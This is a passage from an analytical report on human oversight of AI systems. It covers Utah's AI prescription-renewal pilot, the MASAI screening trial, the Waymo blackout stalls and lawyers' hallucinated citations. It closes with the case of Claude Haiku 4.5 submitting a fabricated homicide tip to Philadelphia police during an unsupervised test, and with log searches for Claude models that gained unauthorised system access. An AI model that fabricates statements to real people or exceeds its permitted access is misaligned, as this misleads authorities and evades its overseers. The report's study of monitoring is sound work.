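The signed agreement has no provision that automatically returns the pilot to full review. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the Office can demand fuller reports and a corrective plan, and an inadequate plan ends the agreement. Either side can also end it at any time for any reason, and the Office's director can amend the safety protocol in writing. Officials could therefore restore full review, but only after noticing a problem and deciding to act.

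The agreement also gives them no threshold for acting. It lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI and how often patients or pharmacists ask for a human, but it does not say what levels would be too low or too high.

Later Utah agreements are stricter. Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, needs more than 98% agreement with physicians over its first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Two newer pilots, Nolla Health's for mild acne and Expect Fitness's for physical therapy, let an AI system diagnose and treat patients. The Office's published answers on these pilots describe a first stage in which two independent physicians approve every prescription. To advance, a system needs at least 95% agreement over hundreds of cases and no missed "hard stops", which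 are conditions that require it to block a patient or hand the case over.

These newer pilots also require the company to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours. The report suspends autonomous operation and returns the system to full physician review, a trigger that the Doctronic agreement lacks.

### The first results

In May 2026, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare reported the percentages. The table scales them up to 1,000 requests, but the actual sample was small.

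| What happened | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 720 |
| First physician agreed | 655 |
| First physician wanted more information, second physician sided with the AI | 43 |
| Neither physician accepted the renewal as it stood | 22 |
| AI escalated the request | 280 |
| Physicians agreed with the escalation | 193 |
| Physicians called it overly cautious | 87 |

The first physician thus agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of two physicians agreed with 97%. The second review could only raise the agreement rate, because it covered only the renewals that the first physician had questioned. No second physician reviewed the 655 renewals that the first accepted, and one would probably have questioned some of those too.

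The remaining 9% is not an error rate either, because a physician who asks for more information may still approve the renewal once it arrives.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the state's medical board, describes the system's overcaution as good. Overcaution is the safer kind of mistake, but it takes up physicians' time. Fierce Healthcare quoted Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz as saying that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Loosening the rules after phase 1 would make the record from its 250 patients less informative, because the physicians reviewed a more cautious version.

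The results also allow an estimate of how much physician time phase 3 would save. If the AI keeps escalating 28% of requests and physicians sample 5–10% of the rest, they will review about a third of all requests. If tuning removed every overly cautious escalation and no others, they would review about a quarter. Most of this work would come from escalated requests, so the escalation rate affects physicians' workload far more than the size of the sample does.

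### When reviewers disagree with one another

The same slides report that reviewers agree with the AI's recommendations as often as they agree with each other. This is a reasonable defence of the 91%, because renewal decisions involve judgement. One careful physician may want a fresh blood test where another would wait until the next visit. If two physicians disagree on 9% of cases, even an excellent system cannot agree with both of them every time.

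It also means the agreement rate is a poor measure of how often the AI is wrong. Suppose every renewal has a right answer and two physicians disagree on 9% of them. One physician is wrong in each of those cases, so their average error rate is at least 4.5%, and higher if they sometimes make the same mistake. If the AI and a physician each made independent errors in 4.7% of cases, they would also disagree about 9% of the time. But an AI that tended to make the same mistakes as physicians could be wrong just as often and agree with them much more.

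The earlier correction for missed errors and false alarms shows how uncertain the result is. If physicians flag 9% of renewals as errors and catch 80% of the real errors, the true error rate is 7.8% if they wrongly question 3% of good renewals, but 1.4% if they wrongly question 8%. Both false-alarm rates are plausible when physicians differ this much, and more reviews of the same kind would not show which is right.

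Disagreement between reviewers therefore limits what an operator can measure, however many hours of review it pays for. One remedy is to have two physicians judge the same random cases independently and a third settle the differences, which costs more than twice as much per case. Another is to grade the disagreements by possible harm, as Doctronic did. *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy from about three months into the pilot, reported that every disagreement fell between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". That is more reassuring than the 91% alone, although the analysis came from the company.

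Doctronic's own physicians also reviewed whether its AI was right, and the company needs high agreement to advance to the next stage. The physicians may have been careful, but a state that plans to remove physicians based on their judgments should want people outside the company to check a sample.

The reviewers also relied on information that the AI had gathered. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists what a full health record includes but a dispensing record does not: laboratory results, blood pressure readings, discharge summaries, and new diagnoses that a patient may not think to mention. If a patient does not mention that their kidneys are failing, the AI and the physician may both approve a drug that has become dangerous, and the case counts as agreement.

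The Office considered requiring access to patients' full records, but instead recommended that Doctronic ask patients for access or offer a free video appointment, and record the reasons of those who decline. It argued that many ordinary renewals are approved with equally little information, and that a strict rule would exclude people without a regular doctor, about 22% of adults in Utah by one estimate. These are good reasons to avoid a strict rule, but the Office also conceded that missing information matters most in chronic disease, which this pilot treats.

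### The dispute over removing physicians

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that each refill is a clinical decision that requires adjusting doses and checking for side effects and interactions. It also warned that patients who keep renewing without assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

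The next day, the state refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that medical professionals had vetted the plan, that a physician was approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, and that they could modify or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. This answers the demand for immediate suspension fairly well, but it does much less to answer the board's underlying objection, because the pilot is meant to find out whether those physicians can stop approving renewals, and the benchmarks have no numbers.

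In a letter of 25 June about the later phases, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internists, wrote that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe to use independently. It also warned of automation bias, which experiments have found even in physicians trained to use AI. The College opposes any move to autonomous renewals until there is independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the system misses clinically important problems, wrongly approves or denies renewals, or serves some groups of patients worse than others.

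*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an analysis in *JAMA Health Forum*, says the pilot has meaningful safeguards. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, the analysis also found that evidence from before launch was limited and that questions about accountability were unresolved. Doctronic's application relied on the company's own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Urgent care mostly involves new complaints, and the study did not test whether an old treatment still suits the patient, which is what a renewal depends on.

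In response to the criticism, the state set up a joint working group with the board and began an independent evaluation of Doctronic's data. It also removed two drugs from the list, one of them flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, the Office's memorandum proposed that the AI ask about signs of bleeding before every refill and escalate if the patient reports any. Patients would also see a physician at around day 90 and have a physician's review twice a year after that, which puts physician time where an error would do the most harm.

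Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In the memorandum, the Office proposed removing the disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals. A company that owes at most a few hundred dollars for an error has little financial reason to pay for review, however badly the error harms the patient.

Seven months into the partnership, Fierce Healthcare found the pilot still in phase 1. The pilot's first term ran to October 2026, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes any continuation as a new decision, not an automatic renewal. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported on 6 October that the state had approved three more pilots, which could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review. *Utah launches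 health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported that the state announced outside evaluators along with the new pilots.

### What 250 patients can show

Phase 1 can reveal common problems. If the AI misread one label in 20 or regularly failed to ask about other medicines, physicians would probably notice within a few dozen patients. Phase 1 could still miss rare harms, because by the 3/n bound, 250 reviews that find no harm are consistent with a harm rate of up to 1.2%.

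If one patient in 1,000 would receive a seriously harmful renewal, there is a 78% chance that phase 1 would contain no such case and a 29% chance that phases 1 and 2 together would contain none. Early in the pilot, the Office reported that neither Doctronic nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. One would expect that report whether the system was safe or harmed one patient in 1,000.

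Suppose checking a renewal takes $5 of a physician's time, physicians catch half of the serious errors, and each catch prevents a $10,000 loss. Review is then worth its cost as long as more than 0.1% of renewals contain a serious error. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the state would need about 3,000 reviews that find no serious errors if physicians caught every one, or about 6,000 if they caught half. Phase 1 ends long before that many reviews, too early to know whether physician review has stopped being worth its cost.

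The patients are also spread over many drugs. The list has about 190, so 250 patients average little more than one per drug, and a few popular drugs will account for most of the patients. The new rule of 250 prescriptions per medication group improves on this. If the groups resemble the nine or so classes on the drug list, the state will have more than 2,000 physician-approved renewals before the last group advances. Even then, a danger confined to one uncommon drug could go unnoticed.

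Some harms appear months after a physician approves a renewal. For example, a patient who should have stopped taking a blood-pressure tablet may fall because of it. Doctronic has to report adverse outcomes it learns of, but it may never hear that a patient went to a hospital. Following up a random group of patients, and comparing them with similar patients who renewed through an ordinary clinic, would reveal more about these harms than having physicians judge whether another thousand renewals looked right.

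Phase 3 would add evidence slowly. If the system renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month and 0.5% contained a serious error, five patients a month would receive a harmful renewal. A 5–10% sample would include one of those cases every two to four months on average.

### Risk-based reading in the MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial of breast cancer screening is an example of stronger evidence for reducing review. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden, and the trial tested whether an AI risk score could identify which scans need both readers.

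Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the AI group, the system scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan scored 10. The radiologists saw the scores, and for higher scores the system also marked suspicious areas.

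*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI)* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the reading workload and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading without AI in the MASAI study* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening. These include cancers that the readers missed.

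| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists using AI did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same rate of false positives. At 50 scans an hour, this saved nearly 1,000 hours of specialist time. Finding more cancers at screening is not always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, are more informative because they came to light without anyone looking for the AI's mistakes. The AI group had 12% fewer of them per woman screened, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to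 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the new method if the results ruled out an increase of 20% or more, which they narrowly did.

Data from 106,000 women showed that the AI did not make interval cancers much more common, but even that many women were too few to establish that it reduced them. Because these cancers affected fewer than two women in 1,000, 250 patients can prove very little about an outcome this rare.

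MASAI also removed much less human judgement than Utah plans to. At least one radiologist read each mammogram, whereas in phase 3 most of Doctronic's renewals would reach the pharmacy without a physician having seen them. The trial supports using a risk score to allocate the second review, but it doesn't directly support dropping the first. It ran at four sites in one region of Sweden with one AI product, and it can't separate the effect of the score from the effect of the marks on the image. A hospital with different scanners or less experienced radiologists could get different results.

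Still, the trial's design would suit other kinds of review. An operator could randomly assign cases to full or reduced review, decide in advance how large an increase in harm it would accept, and then count the errors that later surface on their own. The main drawback is the wait for results. The interval cancer results came out in January 2026, more than three years after the last women joined, and newer AI systems were available by then.

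### Whether reviewers keep their skill

Plans for reducing review assume that experts could take over again if needed, but a study of colonoscopy suggests that this may not hold. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the live video.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres then used it for some colonoscopies and not others, depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage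 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may explain the fall. The patients may have differed in ways that the researchers' statistical adjustments did not capture. Venet Osmani, who studies clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI arrived, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist at University College London, however, treated the result in a commentary as a reason to temper enthusiasm for rapid adoption.

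With AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below their unaided rate before AI was introduced. This figure fits both readings. The AI may have made up for only part of the skill the doctors had lost, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find and the doctors were as good as ever. Three months is also a short time for experienced specialists to lose a skill, though it may be long enough for them to start waiting for the AI to point something out. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI, then tested them all unaided every few months, could settle the matter. For now, the study is a good reason to watch for loss of skill, but it provides only weak evidence of how large that loss is.

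If the effect is real, it could make later review much less reliable. Suppose reviewers' catch rate fell from 80% to 63%, the same proportional drop as in the adenoma detection rate. If reviewers checked every output and 5% contained errors, the share of outputs with uncaught errors would rise from 1.0% to 1.8%. The AI would seem to have improved, because reviewers would flag fewer errors.

A staged deployment measures its reviewers at the start, when they have recently done the whole job themselves. An emergency might force a return to full review years later, when the physicians have mostly been reading histories that an AI took. In Utah they would still handle escalated cases, which should keep them in practice with complicated patients. But they would get less practice at spotting patients who only look routine, the ones the AI is most likely to fail to escalate. The company would also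 need about three times as much physician time as in phase 3, at short notice. If it couldn't find enough physicians, it would have to rush the reviews or stop renewing prescriptions for people who depend on them.

Having reviewers do some cases from start to finish without AI would help preserve their skill and show whether it was slipping. If an unaided case takes twice as long as a review, doing one case in ten this way adds 10% to the cost of full review. The percentage would be higher in phase 3, because the extra cases would come on top of much less review. An operator that has just cut its physicians' hours to save money will be reluctant to pay for this, especially while the AI seems to be working well.

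## Case reports: errors that overwhelmed, bypassed or outran human review

An operator that has cut its reviewers' hours may not learn how much it needed them until something goes wrong. Case reports give far more detail about individual failures than a revert rate or an average catch rate can. But they leave out the outputs that reviewers handled well, so they can't show how often review fails. They are more useful for finding weak points that the formulas and experiments left out, such as a queue of unanswered questions or a mistake that nobody finds for ten weeks.

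### Too many cars asking at once

Waymo's driverless taxis escalate uncertain decisions to remote workers, whose advice the cars can use or reject. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), these workers respond to requests and do not watch the cars continuously. In February 2026, about 70 of them were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one worker for every 43 vehicles.

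On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and they wait for the answer. This worked without notable trouble for the first few hours. In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) wrote that requests rose well above their usual volume at about 5 pm. Answers slowed, and some cars stood at dark intersections waiting for them. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

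According to the filing, 829 cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the state's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. The cars drove on after over 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve them after the rest. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have counted each stop as a separate car.

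Some of the stops were not at dark traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. Even if every long stop had been at a dark light, roughly three-quarters of the crossings would have involved no long wait.

According to SFCTA, stopped Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had started the blackout. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and in one case emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes.

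The harm came from slow rather than wrong answers. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. However, the software determined how often the cars asked for help and what they did while they waited. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the industry standard for automated driving should set a minimum for the safe state a car must reach when it can't continue. A car waiting for an answer at the kerb does much less harm than one waiting just as long in an intersection.

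### Why staffing for average demand fails

Suppose a fleet has 500 cars and each needs help once every 50 minutes on average, so that together they send ten requests a minute. Ten remote workers who take 30 seconds per request can answer 20 a minute, twice the usual demand. If the cars run into trouble independently, more than 20 requests will arrive in the same minute only about once every ten hours, and the resulting queue will clear almost immediately.

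Now a blackout makes each moving car request help every five minutes. Requests rise tenfold, to 100 a minute, but the staff can still answer only 20. The queue at first grows by 80 cars a minute, and it levels off only because waiting cars send no new requests. By then about 100 cars are moving and 400 are stopped, and each request waits about 20 minutes for an answer.

Twice the necessary staff was plenty when the cars' requests for help were independent. In the blackout, all the cars ran the same software and met the same unfamiliar situation, so they requested help at the same time. To keep up, the company would need 50 workers instead of ten. On ordinary days those 50 would be busy only a tenth of the time, and each answer would cost five times as much.

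A larger fleet makes the problem worse if the company staffs it for ordinary days. With 5,000 cars, chance variations are smaller relative to the average, so about 66 workers, rather than 100, would keep overloads as rare as before. But if a blackout hit the whole fleet, only 13% of the cars would be moving, compared with 20% in the smaller fleet. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the company had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. At the February ratio, 20,000 cars would require about 470 remote workers on duty. At a hearing in March, company representatives declined to tell San Francisco's supervisors the current ratio.

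The same thing can happen wherever a system escalates unfamiliar cases. If an insurer changes its rules and its AI system detects the change, the system may refer thousands of requests to nurses on the same morning. An operator can decide beforehand which cases reviewers should see first and what happens to the others while they wait.

Waymo mostly chose to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so they send fewer requests. It has also set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. The alert works like the control charts described earlier, except that it can go off within minutes of a surge. The company can then start taking cars off the road.

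Fewer confirmations mean more crossings that no human has approved. Waymo says it introduced the confirmations as a precaution during early deployment and is now adapting them to its larger scale. That makes sense if remote workers nearly always told the cars to go, but Waymo's account of the blackout doesn't include how often they told a car to wait.

### Lawyers who were obliged to check

A lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for its accuracy, including whether the earlier decisions it cites exist. This amounts to a legal duty of expert review before release. Chatbots sometimes invent decisions, with plausible names, dates and quotations, and many lawyers have cited them in filings without checking.

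eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) names *Mata v. Avianca* as one of the first such cases. A passenger had sued the airline Avianca over an injury from a metal serving cart. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to look for precedents. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court in New York, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca read it for flow and obvious mistakes but didn't look up the decisions.

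Six of the decisions did not exist. Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find several of the cases, and the judge ordered the plaintiff's lawyers to produce them. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it had answered yes. The plaintiff's lawyers then gave the court texts that ChatGPT had written.

In June 2023 the judge, P. Kevin Castel, fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. They also had to write to their client and to each real judge falsely named as an author of the texts. Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for assistance, but held that lawyers must still make sure their filings are accurate. He added that the case would have looked quite different if the two lawyers had admitted the problem when Avianca first raised it.

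Two qualified people handled the filing, but neither checked it. LoDuca relied on Schwartz, who relied on ChatGPT, even to confirm its own answers. An operator that requires two signatures could easily count such a filing as double-reviewed.

Penalties have since become much larger. A federal court in Oregon imposed sanctions of more than $100,000 on one lawyer, according to heise online's *AI hallucinations in court* (2026). Florida's court rules now require filings to include a verification that the cited authorities exist and are cited accurately, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

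### Why the duty does not ensure the check

Suppose a filing cites 20 decisions and the lawyer's time costs $300 an hour. Finding and reading the decisions without AI would take eight hours, or $2,400. AI could produce the list in minutes, but the lawyer would still have to check it. Looking up each decision to confirm that it exists would take two minutes, or 40 minutes and $200 in all. Reading each one to confirm that it supports the argument would take 20 minutes, or nearly seven hours and $2,000 in all. A lawyer who did the full check would lose most of the time that AI saved.

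A fine for citing invented decisions gives the lawyer a reason to check that each decision exists, but little reason to read it. If there is a 5% chance that the filing contains an invented decision and the court discovers it, a $5,000 fine costs $250 on average, slightly more than the $200 it costs to look up every decision. Looking them up removes almost all of that risk, so even a $100,000 fine would add little reason to spend another $2,000 on reading them. Reading would mainly protect against citing a real decision for something it doesn't say, which a busy judge is less likely to notice.

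Citing a real decision for a claim it doesn't support may also be a common error. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study in which specialised legal research tools, which search real legal databases, hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. The study counted such citations among the hallucinations. Many of them would pass under a rule that a lawyer can satisfy by looking up case names.

The quick check costs so little that the arithmetic doesn't explain why lawyers skip it. One reason is that some don't know the risk. Schwartz told the court he had not realised that ChatGPT could invent cases. A lawyer who thinks the error rate is zero will see no point in checking, whatever the fine. Software that looks up every citation automatically would help such lawyers more than a larger fine, because it would work even if they saw no reason to check. It would also leave lawyers more time for the reading that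 software can't yet be trusted to do alone.

### What the count of invented citations leaves out

The best-known record of these failures, a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin, listed 2,184 cases worldwide on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal-technology company Vaquill (2026). eDiscovery Today had reported 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 in mid-December. On these figures, the database grew by about three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and about five a day from then until October 2026.

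The total is still growing fast, but the pace seems to have been fairly steady in 2026. Larger penalties may have helped, or lawyers may have begun using better tools. Charlotin may also have had limited time to find and add cases. In Canada, the number of decisions with fictitious citations was still accelerating in the spring. National Magazine (2026) reports seven in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 51 in the first three and a half months of 2026, and concludes that measures aimed at lawyers and litigants had not slowed the rise.

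None of these counts gives an error rate, which would require the total number of AI-assisted filings. The 1,492 known cases in the United States would be about 1.5% of 100,000 such filings over the period, or 0.015% of ten million. The database also omits invented decisions that lawyers found and removed before filing, so it doesn't show how often review succeeded.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* omits fake citations that nobody noticed, because it includes only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. Not every case in it is a failure of expert review. Ochsner, in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, notes that many of the invented citations came from people who represented themselves. They may have had neither the training nor the paid databases to check a chatbot's answers, so judges and opposing lawyers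 had to do it.

### A false tip that nobody found for ten weeks

In July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. The pages were real, so the model's actions had real consequences, but no person approved each action. The company relied on instructions given to the model beforehand and searches of its logs afterwards.

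On 18 July Claude reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. It filled in and submitted the form for one case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which Claude claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene. The page contained no description of a perpetrator. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

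Anthropic found the false tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The company told the police on 7 October, CBS News reported, and published its account two days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable". They had not known about the tip because their website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

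Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases as having had "minimal real-world impact". That seems right for the tip, but only because the spam filter caught it. If the tip had reached a detective, the police might have spent days looking for a witness who didn't exist, and Anthropic's discovery in late September would have come too late to prevent it.

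Review after release therefore loses value with every day of delay. If only a fraction v of the loss can still be prevented when a reviewer finds an error, review pays for itself only while

p > c/(vsL).

The 2.5% threshold from the earlier example rises to 5% if half the harm has already happened when a reviewer finds the error, and to 25% if nine-tenths has. A reviewer can catch every error and still prevent none of the harm if it has all happened by then.

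Late review can still stop the system from repeating a mistake. A system that sends one false tip a week will send one or two if reviewers find the problem after three days, and about ten if they find it after 72. Christiano's bound on the total loss from low-stakes decisions is 24 times as large for a 72-day delay as for a three-day delay.

### Searching more logs than people can read

Faster detection is hard because there are so many logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an earlier search, made after Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The company first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across the set in August while assembling material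 for the outside evaluator METR.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. One person reading those 9.2 million transcripts at one minute each would need about 77 working years, so human reviewers can only check a sample of such a search.

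Anthropic published this result on 9 September, nearly three weeks before it found the police tip. This doesn't prove that the search missed something it should have caught, because the search was for intrusions into other systems and the company considers the tip much less severe. But it does show that someone has to decide what to search for, and a search for intrusions may miss a polite message in a public form.

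Reading a random sample of one transcript in 1,000 would not have helped much either, since reviewers would have had a 0.1% chance of seeing this one. Requiring a person to approve every form would have stopped the tip before it was sent. It would also have taken far less time than reading every log, provided that forms were a small share of what the model did. If forms were common, the approvers could soon have suffered from approval fatigue.

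After the discovery, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also began changing its training to make it less likely. Without live access, a false tip in a test can't reach the police, so a delay in finding it does much less harm. But tests on copies of websites may not reveal everything a model would do on real ones. Customers will still use the models on the live internet, where a false statement can reach someone long before anyone reads the log.
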